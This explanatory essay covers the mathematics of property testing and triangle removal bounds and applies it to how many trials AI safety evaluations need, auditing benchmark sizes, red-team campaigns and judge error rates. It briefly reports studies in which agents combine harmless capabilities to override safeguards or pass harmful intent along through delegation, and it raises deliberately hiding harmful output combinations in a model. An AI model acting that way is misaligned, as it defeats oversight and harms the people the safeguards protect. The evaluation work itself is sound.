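The tower function describes this kind of growth:

| k | tow(k) |
|---|---|
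| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 16 |
| 4 | 65,536 |
| 5 | 2^65,536, a number with 19,729 digits |

Nobody could write out tow(6), because its number of digits is itself a 19,728-digit number. The regularity lemma bounds the number of groups by a tower of twos. Each round of refinement adds about one two to the tower, and the number of rounds is polynomial in 1/ε, so the tower's height is too. The number of triangles that the removal lemma guarantees has t³ in the denominator, so the bound on 1/δ is also a tower of this kind.

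In 1997 Timothy Gowers constructed graphs for which every regular division has a tower-type number of groups, so a proof that uses the regularity lemma can't avoid the tower. His result doesn't show that testing for triangles requires that many samples, because a graph can need an enormous number of groups and still contain so many triangles that the tester rejects it after a few samples.

In 2011, Jacob Fox found a proof that avoids the regularity lemma and reduces the tower's height to a constant times log(1/ε). It still refines a division in rounds, with exponential growth in each, but it needs far fewer rounds because it tracks progress with a form of entropy instead of squared densities. Moshkovitz and Shapira later reached the same height using a weaker form of regularity. If the constant were 1 and the logarithm had base 2, an ε of 1/32 would give tow(5) and an ε of 1/64 would give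 tow(6). These numbers are far smaller than a tower of millions of twos, but still far too large to use as sample sizes.

### What is known to be necessary

The tower bounds all guarantee that a certain number of queries is enough. Proving that a tester needs many queries requires constructing a graph that is ε-far from triangle-free but contains very few triangles. The best constructions use sets of whole numbers in which no three members are evenly spaced, such as {1, 2, 4, 5}.

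Let S be such a set, with members between 1 and N. The graph has three rows of vertices, numbered 1 to N, 1 to 2N and 1 to 3N. For every x from 1 to N and every a in S, edges join x in the top row, x + a in the middle row and x + 2a in the bottom row to form a triangle. In any triangle in the graph, the vertex number increases by a from the top row to the middle, by b from the middle to the bottom, and by 2c from the top to the bottom, where a, b and c are all in S. So a + b = 2c, which means c is halfway between a and b. Since S has no three evenly spaced members, a, b and c must all be equal, so the graph has no triangles other than those used to build it.

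With {1, 2, 4, 5} and N = 5, this gives a graph with 30 vertices and 20 triangles, no two of which share an edge. Destroying all the triangles therefore requires removing at least 20 edges, which is about 2.2% of n². But only 20 of the 4,060 vertex triples are triangles, or about one in 200.

In general the graph has 6N vertices, ε is the size of S divided by 36N, and the share of triangles is about ε/N. (Replacing every vertex with a block of copies gives larger graphs with the same ε and share of triangles.) A large N makes triangles rare, but it also makes ε small unless S contains a large share of the numbers up to N. In 1946 Felix Behrend showed how to build sets whose share of the numbers up to N shrinks more slowly than any fixed power of 1/N. He represented numbers as points in a many-dimensional space and kept those on the surface of a sphere, where no point lies halfway between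 two others.

These sets lead to a lower bound of

1/δ ≥ (1/ε)^(c·log(1/ε)).

The exponent grows as ε shrinks, so this eventually exceeds any fixed power of 1/ε. The triangle tester samples at least about (1/δ)^(1/3) vertices, so no number of queries polynomial in 1/ε is enough for it.

The constant c has improved in recent years. With logarithms to base 2, Behrend's sets give a c of 0.125. Later work on sets of grid points without "corners", which are triples of the form (x, y), (x + d, y) and (x, y + d), raised it to about 0.301. Hunter (2025), in *An Improved Construction for the Triangle Removal Lemma*, doubled it to 1/(4·log₂(4/3)), or about 0.602. (The paper prints the value as 1.6601, which is the reciprocal.)

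Hunter's improvement comes from replacing the box in the earlier construction with a ball. The construction needs a region of space where the sum of two random points from the region often falls inside it too. In D dimensions, the probability of this is about (3/4)^D for the box and at least about (3/4)^(D/2) for the ball.

The table only illustrates how fast the lower bound grows, because the theorem describes what happens as ε approaches zero and leaves out smaller factors that could matter at these values of ε.

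| ε | 1/ε | 1/δ if c = 1 | 1/δ if c = 0.602 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 2,100 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 10⁸ |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 8 × 10²⁹ | 10¹⁸ |

The cube roots of the last column give samples of about 5, 460 and one million vertices, so the sample size proven necessary is quite modest for the larger values of ε. Even with c = 1, the formula does not reach tow(5) until ε falls to 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷.

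So the number of queries needed to test triangle-freeness lies somewhere between a lower bound that grows slightly faster than any polynomial and an upper bound that is a tower of exponents, and nobody knows where. The gap was still open in October 2026, although many other old problems were solved that autumn. On 6 October, OpenAI released AI-generated papers on 372 open problems, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release, has 37 entries in combinatorics, and none of their titles mentions a new bound for the removal lemma. One entry concerns "random triangle removal", a different problem about a process that deletes randomly chosen triangles until none are left. No paper closing the gap appears to have come out by early December.

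### Properties that are cheap to test

Testing triangle-freeness takes more queries than testing some properties that sound harder. A graph is k-colourable if its vertices can be coloured with k colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. Deciding this exactly is computationally hard for large graphs, even with three colours. Yet Gishboliner and Shapira report that a one-sided tester needs to draw only about k/ε vertices, up to logarithmic factors, and check whether the graph they form is k-colourable. The number can be this small because the tester may give either answer on graphs that are only nearly k-colourable, and because computing time isn't counted.

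A graph is 2-colourable exactly when it contains no odd cycle, so this property forbids triangles and all longer odd cycles. Any graph that is ε-far from triangle-free is therefore also ε-far from 2-colourable. The tester for 2-colourability rejects such a graph easily because any odd cycle in the sample is enough, whereas the triangle tester must find one of length three. In the graphs built from Behrend's sets, longer odd cycles are common and triangles are rare.

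Squares are also easier to find than triangles. A graph that is ε-far from containing no square (a cycle of four vertices) must have at least εn² edges, because removing all its edges would also remove every square. In a graph with that many edges, at least about 16ε⁴ of all ordered quadruples of vertices form a square, which is one in 625 when ε is 0.1. The argument fails for triangles because a graph can have n²/4 edges and no triangle. Noga Alon proved more generally that the number of queries needed to test for a forbidden subgraph is polynomial in 1/ε if the subgraph is 2-colourable, as a square is, and grows faster than any polynomial if it is not.

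Assumptions about the input can also reduce the number of samples needed. *Minimum-degree thresholds beyond bounded colourability* describes a result of Fox and Wigderson for graphs in which every vertex has edges to more than a third of the others, by some fixed margin. In these graphs δ is at least proportional to ε, so a number of random triples proportional to 1/ε is enough to find a triangle. If the minimum-degree requirement drops below a third, the number of triples needed again grows faster than any polynomial in 1/ε.

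### Tower bounds that disappeared

A tower-type guarantee may reflect the method of proof more than the problem, as happened with a close relative of the triangle removal lemma. The relative concerns strings of n bits, which are added position by position without carrying, so that 1 + 1 = 0. Given three sets of strings X, Y and Z, a triangle is a choice of x from X, y from Y and z from Z that add up to zero. Ben Green proved that if the sets contain less than a δ-fraction of the possible triangles, then deleting an ε-fraction of all strings from the sets can remove every triangle. Green's bound on 1/δ was a tower with a height polynomial in 1/ε, and Fox's work on graphs later reduced the height to the order of log(1/ε).

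Fox and Lovász (2017), in *A tight bound for Green's arithmetic triangle removal lemma in vector spaces*, replaced the tower with a polynomial. They proved that δ can be as large as (ε/3)^13.239. This exponent is the best possible, because an existing construction, based on an algorithm for multiplying matrices, had already shown that it could not be lower. According to Fox and Lovász, many people had expected better constructions to push the exponent higher, and some thought that no polynomial bound would hold. For strings of the digits 0, 1 and 2, the best possible exponent is about 13.901.

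The proof became possible after a breakthrough showing that sets of digit strings without evenly spaced triples must be much smaller than Behrend's sets of whole numbers. For graphs in general, however, Behrend's sets rule out a polynomial bound. Even a polynomial bound can be too large to be practical. At an ε of 0.1, the guarantee of Fox and Lovász allows 1/δ to be as large as 3.6 × 10¹⁹.

A tester can also look for a fixed pattern, such as three numbers in decreasing order, in a permutation, which is an ordering of the numbers from 1 to n. The distance between two permutations is the fraction of pairs that they put in opposite orders. Klimošová and Král' proved that a sample whose size depends only on ε is always enough, but their bound was of Ackermann type, which grows even faster than a tower. Gishboliner and Shapira report that Fox and Wei later announced a polynomial bound for any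 single forbidden pattern.

### Properties that really are expensive

Some properties require a tower-sized sample or a larger one. These properties forbid an infinite list of subgraphs. Gishboliner and Shapira note that for any function of ε, however fast it grows as ε shrinks, there is a list that requires more samples than that function gives.

Suppose a property forbids odd cycles of certain lengths, and the list of forbidden lengths jumps from 101 to some enormous odd number L. Arrange a very large number n of vertices in a ring of 103 equal groups, and join every vertex to all vertices in the two neighbouring groups. An odd cycle has to go all the way round the ring, so it has at least 103 vertices, and the shortest forbidden cycle in the graph therefore has L. Destroying all the forbidden cycles takes about as many edge removals as there are edges between two neighbouring groups, or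 n²/103², so the graph is ε-far from the property for an ε just below one in 10,000. But a sample of fewer than L vertices can't contain a forbidden cycle, and L can be arbitrarily large, even larger than tow(100).

Testers also have to do more work to tolerate small defects. A graph made of two equal groups, with every possible edge between them and none inside, contains no triangles. Adding 0.001n² edges inside one of the groups turns about three triples in a thousand into triangles. The triangle tester will reject this graph after a few hundred random triples, although removing the added edges would repair it. To distinguish graphs with a few defects from graphs with many, a tester has to estimate how far a graph is from being triangle-free.

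Fischer and Newman proved that every testable property of dense graphs allows such an estimate. Their method needed a sample at least as large as a tower of exponents whose height was the number of vertices needed for the simple test. More recent work, surveyed by Gishboliner and Shapira, has reduced this to roughly a double exponential of that number. It is still not known whether a polynomial increase would be enough.

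For ordered patterns in tables of zeros and ones, the hoped-for polynomial bound turned out not to exist. Fix a small k × k pattern. A copy of it in a large n × n table is a set of k rows and k columns that, taken in order, form the pattern where they cross. If the order of rows and columns doesn't matter, a table that is ε-far from having no copies contains at least a share of the maximum number that is polynomial in ε. Alon, Fischer and Newman conjectured that the same holds when order matters. In 2025, Gishboliner and Shapira listed this conjecture among the key open problems in the field. At that time nobody could prove it even for the 2 × 2 pattern with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

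The AI-generated results that OpenAI released in October 2026 include a proof (entry 190 in the *OpenAI Math Collection*) that polynomial removal fails for ordered binary matrices. Alon and Ben-Eliezer had already proved a polynomial bound for tables that contain at least εn² copies of the pattern with no entries in common, so the counterexamples must have very few such copies and still need many changes to remove the pattern. This can't happen with triangles, because removing an edge never creates a new triangle, whereas changing an entry in a table can destroy one copy of a pattern and create another. The best general guarantee for ordered tables is at least of tower type, so the number of queries needed to test them now has the same kind of gap as for triangle-freeness.

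## Which safety questions behave like counting failures and which like finding triangles

When a judge can tell whether an output is harmful from that output alone, a random trial reveals a failure with probability equal to the failure rate. About 3/ε clean trials therefore give 95% confidence that the rate is below ε, however complicated the model is, and the number of tests never grows like a tower. In property testing terms, the share of outputs that would have to change to make the system safe equals the share that reveals the problem. With triangles these two shares can be very different, and the tower comes from trying to bound one by the other.

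A trial can also be a long conversation or an agent's whole task. As long as the trials are independent and the judge gives one verdict on each, the tester is still counting failures.

### When harm needs several outputs

Faster growth requires that a defect shows only when the judge looks at several outputs together, and that a system can be far from safe while few random groups of outputs show the defect. A model that answers half of all questions as if the year were 2020 and the other half as if it were 2025 meets only the first condition. No single answer is inconsistent, but half of all random pairs are, so five pairs expose the problem with 97% probability.

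Suppose a bank has 1,000 customers, and each customer's record is split into three fragments that identify the customer only when all three are combined. The bank's chatbot has 3,000 equally likely answers, each containing a different fragment. Making the chatbot safe means changing at least one answer per customer, or at least a third of all answers. Yet three random answers have about a 1 in 4.5 million chance of exposing anyone.

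The tester can do better by collecting many answers and checking every set of three. As with the triangle tester, if a share δ of all triples is harmful, the sample needs at least on the order of δ^(−1/3) answers for a good chance of finding one. For the bank's chatbot, about 430 different answers, which contain 13 million triples, give a 95% chance. If each fragment carried a customer number, a computer could sort the answers, but otherwise a person or a program has to judge the triples.

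The table compares this with harms that need only one or two answers. In every case, the number of harmful sets is a third of the number of answers, and no two sets overlap, so making the system safe means changing a third of the answers.

| Answers needed to cause harm | Sample for a 95% chance, out of 3,000 answers | Sample for a 95% chance, out of 3 million answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
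| 2 | 160 | 5,200 |
| 3 | 430 | 43,000 |

If there are a thousand times as many possible answers, the single-answer test still needs the same number of sampled answers and judgements. The test for harmful triples needs 100 times as many sampled answers and about a million times as many judgements, although the share of answers that must change is still one third.

The cube root of 1/δ is only a minimum. If every harmful triple includes the same answer, and the chatbot gives that answer once in a million times, the tester needs about three million answers to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

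A tester who knows which answers belong together can avoid most of this work by picking customers at random and asking for all three fragments of each record. Each customer is then one trial, and the 3/ε rule applies again. The problem remains hard when nobody knows in advance which answers to combine.

The risk also depends on how many answers a real person could collect. Someone who reads 100 different answers has about a 3.5% chance of exposing a customer, while someone who collects all 3,000 exposes everyone. To measure the risk from people who read 100 answers, the tester can treat each batch of 100 as one trial and count the batches that expose someone.

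### Contradictions, harmless pieces and teams of agents

Some contradictions take few queries to find even though they involve three answers. Suppose a model compares every pair of options on a long list and always gives the same verdict on the same pair. It might prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Such a cycle looks like a triangle, but a theorem that Gishboliner and Shapira describe implies that a number of queries polynomial in 1/ε is enough to test for cycles, where ε is the share of comparisons that would have to be reversed to remove all cycles.

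Their survey also covers a broader kind of consistency, whether a set of claims can all be true at once. Suppose a model makes claims about which people in a large group live in the same city, and there are five possible cities. The tester picks people at random and checks whether the claims about just those people can all be true. The number of people needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε, whatever the size of the group. The guarantee is useful only if the model makes claims about a sizeable share of all pairs, because ε is a fraction of all pairs.

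Much less is known about harmless pieces that combine into a harmful whole. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents may be able to reach a forbidden goal together even when neither can reach it alone. The smallest example needs three capabilities, two of which jointly unlock the third. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) mentions the more practical possibility that a group of agents could combine individually harmless capabilities to override safeguards and carry out a cyberattack. Proving that such combinations exist does not show how common they are.

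*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) constructs two families of agents that are safe on every input when they work alone. Agent i from one family and agent j from the other are unsafe together exactly when i = j. With 1,000 agents in each family, every agent has one dangerous partner, so a random pair has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being dangerous. A tester would need to try about 3,000 random pairs for a 95% chance of finding a dangerous one, and testing agents alone would never reveal one.

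Experiments on real language models have also found problems that arise between agents. *Delegated Misalignment* (2026) compares a single agent that receives a harmful request with a principal agent that can pass the task to a subordinate. In one version, the subordinate also has tools. The judge records whether the principal refuses, removes the harmful intent before delegating, or passes it on intact. The study attributes the added risk to delegation itself, since each agent is aligned on its own and none is malicious. *Worse Together* (2026) finds that giving each user a separate agent can make outcomes worse for the group. These agents may have to share resources, such as a computing cluster, while serving users with competing goals.

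*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) concludes that tests of single agents cannot predict collusion, cascading failures or leaks of information between agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends assembling the agents as they will be deployed and running them together in a sandbox for many rounds, because these failures often take time to develop.

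If testers follow that advice, a whole run of the team becomes one trial, and about 3/ε clean runs bound the failure rate for that team. Each run takes more work than a single prompt, but the number of runs needed grows no faster as ε shrinks. Testing becomes hard again when the teams vary, because a hundred different agents can form 161,700 teams of three, and a bound on the average failure rate over random teams gives little information about the worst team. None of these studies establishes how the number of tests needed to find such combinations grows as ε shrinks, and no general law is known.

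### Sampling links from an unknown distribution

In the dense-graph model, a triangle tester can pick any two points and check whether they share an edge. Someone who samples a chat model's ordinary output sees only what the model happens to produce. *Testing Properties of Edge Distributions* (Fei, 2026) studies a version of triangle testing closer to this situation. The tester receives random edges from an unknown distribution over the pairs of n points. It must accept if the edges that can occur form no triangle, and reject if eliminating all triangles would require removing edges with total probability at least ε.

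The number of samples now depends on n, the number of points in the graph. For a fixed small ε, it grows as about n^(4/3) for triangles, n^(9/8) for squares and n for 2-colourability. With a million points, that is about 100 million, 5.6 million and one million samples, ignoring constants and smaller factors.

The removal lemma does not help here because it measures distance as a share of all pairs of points. An unknown distribution can put all its weight on edges that make up a vanishing share of those pairs. Similarly, the prompts and responses that occur in practice are a tiny fraction of all possible strings of words.

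The exponent 4/3 comes from the same calculation as the bank example. Fei uses a rule for harmful sets of k outputs chosen from N possible ones. If breaking every set requires changing outputs with a combined probability of at least ε, a number of samples proportional to N^((k−1)/k)/ε is enough to find a complete set. For triples, this is N^(2/3)/ε. A triangle is a triple of edges, and a graph on n points has about n²/2 possible edges, so the number of samples is proportional to n^(4/3)/ε. The matching lower bound uses graphs in which every edge belongs to exactly one triangle, just as every answer in the bank example belongs to exactly one customer.

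This upper bound, too, can be far above the number of samples a particular system needs. For the bank's 3,000 answers, the formula in the proof gives about 101,000 samples for an 80% chance of finding a harmful triple, but about 370 random samples are enough.

### Accepting systems that are nearly clean

An ordinary property tester may reject a model that has one contradiction in a million answers, which would make the tester useless for most practical purposes. A tolerant tester must accept objects within a small distance ε₁ of having the property and reject those at least ε₂ away, where ε₂ > ε₁. Ordinary testing is the special case where ε₁ is zero, so tolerant testing is at least as hard.

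For single-output failures, the increase in trials is moderate. A test needs about 13/ε trials instead of 3/ε to have a 90% chance of passing a model whose failure rate is ε/3. For joint properties, the difference can be "very dramatic" (Levi and Meiri, 2026, *Tolerant Testers for Subgraph-Freeness*). For example, if no point in a graph has more than a fixed number of edges, an ordinary tester can check for triangles with a number of queries proportional to 1/ε. But estimating the graph's distance from triangle-freeness precisely enough takes a number of queries proportional to the size of the whole graph.

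Tolerant testing takes far fewer queries when the gap between ε₁ and ε₂ is wide. Levi and Meiri's tester distinguishes graphs that are ε-close to triangle-free from those that are slightly more than 3ε-far. If the number of edges per point is capped and averages at least a constant, the number of queries is polynomial in the cap and 1/ε and does not depend on the size of the graph.

The factor of three comes from picking triangles that share no edges until none are left to pick, as in the simple count that precedes the removal lemma. At least one edge of each chosen triangle must be removed, and removing all three edges of each leaves no triangles in the graph, so the number of chosen triangles gives the distance to within a factor of three. The same reasoning works for the bank's chatbot if customers' records overlap, so that one answer can belong to several harmful triples. A tester could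 estimate, to within a factor of three, how many answers have to change, but might find it far harder to tell 1% from 1.1%.

### How far the tower is a fair warning

The tower matters because even when a proof shows that finitely many tests are enough, that number may be too large to run. *Pandora's Toolbox* gives an example that doesn't involve a tower. For a team of n agents with limited resources, watching a finite number of steps is enough to determine whether the team will ever request a dangerous program. That number is N^n, where N depends on the limits on each agent. If N were only 1,000, a team of five would have to be watched for 10¹⁵ steps.

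Harms that need larger groups of outputs could have even weaker guarantees. A hypergraph is like a graph, but each link can join three or more points. *Compactness of abundance in asymmetric hypergraph removal lemmas* (2026) describes the general bounds for removing patterns from hypergraphs as extremely weak.

Simple-looking properties can also lack polynomial bounds. The first counterexample to polynomial removal in ordered tables was a 66 × 66 pattern, but *A Four-by-Four Obstruction to Polynomial Removal for Ordered Binary Matrices* (Wang, 2026) gives one that is only 4 × 4. In one of Wang's tables, with 928 rows and columns, changing 16 entries breaks all 41 million existing copies of the pattern, but removing the pattern altogether takes 256 changes because repairs can create new copies. A developer who patches every known harmful combination of outputs could likewise create new ones.

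One argument against the warning is that these theorems cover the worst case. A property tester has to work on every possible object, including graphs that mathematicians design to hide their triangles. Nothing suggests that ordinary training produces outputs arranged like Behrend's sets, although someone who deliberately hid a harmful combination in a model might choose an arrangement that is just as hard to detect. Even in the worst case, nobody has proved that testing for triangles requires a number of queries that grows as a tower of exponentials.

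Many properties also avoid the tower bound because they have extra structure. *Minimum-degree thresholds beyond bounded colourability* reports that the improvement for triangles in graphs where every point has many edges extends to larger cliques, which are groups of points all joined to one another. When every point has more than a certain number of edges, the share of cliques that a tester can rely on finding is proportional to ε.

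Gishboliner and Shapira describe another way to avoid the tower bound when a graph has low VC-dimension, a measure of how varied its points' sets of neighbours can be. The points of such a graph can be divided into groups so that, between most pairs of groups, nearly all possible edges are present or nearly none are. The number of groups is polynomial in 1/ε, and using this division to prove the removal lemma gives a polynomial bound instead of a tower. If a simple rule determines which outputs are harmful together, the graph of harmful pairs may well have low VC-dimension, but that would have to be checked for each system.

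For AI evaluation, dependence on the number of possible outputs is a more immediate concern than a tower in 1/ε. Even in the simple bank example, the required sample grows a hundredfold when the number of answers grows a thousandfold. Testers who have found some joint failures can check how the number of failures grows with sample size in their own data. Doubling a small sample doubles the expected number of single-output failures, but it quadruples the expected number of harmful pairs and increases the expected number of harmful triples eightfold.

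## Audits of safety benchmarks: which rates a clean result can bound

Most published safety tests check for harms that a judge can recognise in a single output, so the rules for independent trials apply to them. Many use a benchmark, which is a standard set of prompts. Kaur audited eight widely used benchmarks to see which failure rates a clean run, meaning one with no failures, could rule out. One of the best known, AdvBench, has 520 harmful requests, so a clean run bounds the failure rate at 0.57% with 95% confidence. But a model that fails on one prompt in a thousand would still have a clean run 59% of the time.

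Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, part of a security company, and claims no new mathematics. Anyone with a calculator can check the main figures (0.999^520 is 0.59, for example). The audit takes only the number of prompts from each suite. Kaur bases the assumed failure rates on published estimates and uses the same rates for every suite, so the results describe what tests of these sizes can show, not how any model behaved.

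### Eight suites, two jobs

The table gives the chance that a model with a given failure rate completes each suite without a failure. It also gives each suite's power, which here is the chance of detecting a true drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%.

| Suite | Items | Chance of a clean run at 1% | Chance of a clean run at 0.1% | Power to detect a halving from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 8.1% | 77.9% | 14.9% |
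| HarmBench | 400 | 1.8% | 67.0% | 18.7% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.5% | 59.4% | 22.6% |
| SafetyBench (Chinese subset) | 2,100 | below 0.1% | 12.2% | 59.3% |

Ruling out a 1% failure rate takes 299 prompts with no failures, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many. None has the 2,995 needed to rule out 0.1%. The suites are much less useful for detecting improvement. None reaches the customary 80% power when the starting failure rate is 1%, although half do when it is 8%.

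XSTest and SafetyBench, the suites at the two ends of the power range, don't measure harmful answers. XSTest uses 250 safe prompts to test whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test about safety. Kaur includes them because developers cite them to support the same kind of claim. AdvBench and HarmBench do try to elicit harmful answers, but if a developer had halved a 1% failure rate, testing on either suite would fail to show the improvement about four times in five.

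### What a clean result does to the odds

Kaur measures the strength of a clean result by how far it should change an evaluator's mind. Suppose a developer says that new training has halved a model's failure rate from p to p/2. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is the probability of getting one if the rate is still p, divided by the probability if the rate has fallen to p/2. For n independent prompts it is

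Λ = [(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]^n.

Multiplying the earlier odds that the rate is still p by Λ gives the odds after the test. With 520 prompts and p = 0.1%, Λ is 0.77, so an evaluator who started with even odds would still see a 44% chance that the training had done nothing.

If the evaluator wants the odds to shrink to at most τ times their earlier value, the test needs about 2·ln(1/τ)/p clean prompts. Solving for p gives the smallest rate at which a clean run of n prompts is strong enough, which Kaur calls p_min:

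p_min ≈ 2·ln(1/τ)/n.

| Clean prompts | p_min for halving the odds | p_min for cutting them tenfold | p_min for cutting them a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 520 | 0.27% | 0.88% | 1.7% |
| 2,100 | 0.066% | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| 100,000 | 0.0014% | 0.0046% | 0.0092% |

The 2 in the formula comes from comparing p with p/2. If the alternative were a model that never fails, every figure in the table would be about half as large.

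If releasing a bad model does L times as much harm as needlessly delaying a good one, the developer should release only when the odds that the model is bad are below 1/L. If those odds were O before the test, τ = 1/(L × O). For the regulator in the earlier example, with an L of 100 and even odds, τ is 0.01, which takes 915 clean prompts at a p of 1%, 9,204 at 0.1% and 92,097 at 0.01%. With the same L, an evaluator who starts with odds of nine to one that the model is good needs only 478 prompts at 1%.

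Kaur sets 100,000 trials as the largest feasible test and concludes that rates below the table's bottom row require other kinds of evidence. That limit is a judgement about budgets, and Angell and colleagues sampled more than three million responses from a small model. Each tenfold increase in the number of independent trials lowers p_min tenfold.

### When a clean run outweighs a failure

A test with a single harmful answer can provide less evidence about a system's failure rate than a test with none. The next table shows how much each result would change the odds of a failure rate of p versus p/2 in a test of 520 prompts.

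| p | Failures expected at p | Effect of a clean run | Effect of exactly one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.2 | 13.7 times towards p/2 | 6.8 times towards p/2 |
| 0.5% | 2.6 | 3.7 times towards p/2 | 1.8 times towards p/2 |
| 0.2% | 1.0 | 1.7 times towards p/2 | 1.2 times towards p |
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 1.3 times towards p/2 | 1.5 times towards p |
| 0.01% | 0.05 | 1.03 times towards p/2 | 1.95 times towards p |

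At a rate of 1%, the worse model would average about five failures, so a clean run is strong evidence that the tested model is not the worse one. At 0.01%, both models would almost certainly produce a clean run, so seeing one barely changes the odds. But a failure is about twice as likely to come from the worse model, so it nearly doubles the odds that the tested model is the worse one. A clean run and a failure are equally strong evidence when p is about 0.7/n, which is 0.13% for n = 520 prompts.

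Kaur reports that when the worse model's failure rate is 1%, a clean run provides 1.4 times as much evidence as one observed harm. Both results favour the better model at that rate, because the worse model would average five failures. The two results favour different models, with the clean run providing stronger evidence, only when the worse model's rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

This comparison concerns how often a model fails, not whether it can fail. One reproducible example is practically enough to show that a model can give usable bomb instructions, but no number of clean results can show that it is unable to.

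### Campaigns and attack success

Fixed lists of prompts are a poor way to find rare failures because even a bad model passes nearly all of them. Red-teamers, people who try to make a model misbehave, can do much better. Kaur applies the same likelihood ratio to a whole red-teaming campaign. If the campaign would succeed against a dangerous model with probability q₁ and against an acceptable one with probability q₀, an unsuccessful campaign multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀).

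For a q₁ of 90% and a q₀ of 10%, one unsuccessful campaign cuts the odds ninefold. A fixed list would need about 4,400 clean prompts to do the same at a p of 0.1%. Three unsuccessful campaigns would cut the odds by a factor of 729. (Kaur chose these success rates as illustrations and did not measure them.)

A red-teaming campaign of a hundred messages counts as one trial. If the red-teamer has settled on a disguise that the model detects, the next twenty messages will probably fail for the same reason. Counting all hundred as independent attempts would greatly overstate the evidence of safety.

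The value of an unsuccessful campaign also depends on q₀, which reports of attack success omit. Suppose a red team succeeds against 90% of dangerous models but also against 85% of acceptable ones, perhaps because it counts trivial lapses as successes. Five unsuccessful campaigns by this team cut the odds that a model is dangerous by a factor of 7.6, which is less than one unsuccessful campaign by the team above does. If both rates were 90%, an unsuccessful campaign would not change the odds.

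To measure q₁, a developer can run the campaign against a positive control, a model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their campaigns succeed against these models. Measuring q₀ is harder because it requires a model that everyone agrees is acceptable. Even an upper limit on q₀ helps, because it sets a lower limit on how much evidence an unsuccessful campaign provides.

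### Prompts that resemble one another

The figures for the eight suites treat the prompts as independent. But suites often consist of a modest number of templates, each reworded many times. A model that refuses one version of a request will probably refuse the others, so the later versions add little information.

Statisticians correct for this with the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results within a template. A ρ of zero means that the results are unrelated, and a ρ of one means that all versions succeed or fail together. With 25 prompts per template and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. Dividing the number of prompts by it gives the effective sample size, so 500 such prompts are worth about 147 independent ones.

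Correlations can be much larger than 0.1. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tests how well language models recommend maintenance for industrial equipment, using about 45 questions for each underlying rule. The correlation between questions that share a rule averaged 0.896 across 30 models, so the benchmark's roughly 5,000 questions carried as much information as about 130 independent ones. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention by name, four models answered each of 120 prompts five times. Those 2,400 answers carried as much information as 407 independent ones. Neither example concerns safety, and developers seldom publish the correlation for safety benchmarks.

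The effective sample size is an approximation, so using it in the zero-failure formula can give the wrong answer. Suppose a model fails 1% of the time on average, and its failure rate varies across templates according to a beta distribution, the standard choice for this problem, with a ρ of 0.1. The model then has an 8.4% chance of completing 20 templates of 25 prompts without a failure. The formula gives 0.7% if all 500 prompts are treated as independent, and 23% if the effective sample size of 147 is used. Certifying a rate below 1% would take 25 of these templates, or 625 prompts, instead of 299 independent prompts.

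One dataset can also have several effective sample sizes, depending on what is being estimated. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,000 rows of data were worth about 217 independent observations for estimating the median and about 621 for estimating the 95th percentile. An evaluator therefore can't calculate one effective size for a suite and use it for every claim.

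Sampling many responses to each prompt creates the same kind of dependence. Suppose 1% of all possible prompts always produce a harmful answer and the rest never do. A suite of 50 random prompts has a 61% chance of containing none of the bad ones, and sampling 100 responses to each would then yield 5,000 clean responses. Those responses are strong evidence about the 50 prompts but weak evidence about any others. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards institute NIST in February 2026, makes this distinction for benchmark scores in general, separating accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates for the wider population have larger margins of error, and two models can differ significantly on the benchmark but not in that population.

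### Judges that make mistakes

Suppose a model's true failure rate is 10⁻⁵ and a judge catches 90% of failures but also flags one harmless response in a thousand. In a million responses, the judge will flag about nine of the ten real failures and about 1,000 harmless responses. The number of false alarms has a standard deviation of about 32, so the total number of flags looks much the same whether the model has ten failures or none.

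If a tester knows the judge's error rates, a simple formula corrects for them. Let θ be the true failure rate, t the share of failures that the judge catches and a the share of harmless responses that it flags. The judge then flags a fraction f = tθ + a(1 − θ) of all responses, which gives

θ = (f − a)/(t − a).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on medical screening. The correction works well when failures are common, but in the example above, overestimating the false-alarm rate by 1% of its value makes the estimated failure rate negative. Measuring the false-alarm rate that precisely would take about 38 million responses that people had confirmed as harmless.

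Real judges have far higher false-alarm rates than one in a thousand. *AICompanionBench* (2026) tested 20 language models as judges of conversations between people and AI companions, and the judges wrongly flagged between 3% and 90% of the harmless conversations. Even a judge with a 3% false-alarm rate would flag about 16 of 520 harmless responses, so a perfect model would almost never get a clean result. In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that process audio, people checked 500 of a judge's verdicts. The judge had flagged 43 of the 314 safe responses and missed three of the 186 unsafe ones. All 43 wrongly flagged responses began with a clear refusal and went on to discuss the topic harmlessly, for example by explaining why the request was dangerous.

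People can remove false alarms by reviewing every flagged response, which in the first example means about 1,000 reviews per million responses. This review doesn't find failures that the judge missed. If a judge catches only 70% of failures, a model with a 1% failure rate gets through 299 prompts without a flag 12% of the time instead of 5%, and the tester needs 427 clean prompts to bring that back down to 5%. In general, a tester needs about 3/(tε) clean prompts, where t is the fraction of failures the judge catches.

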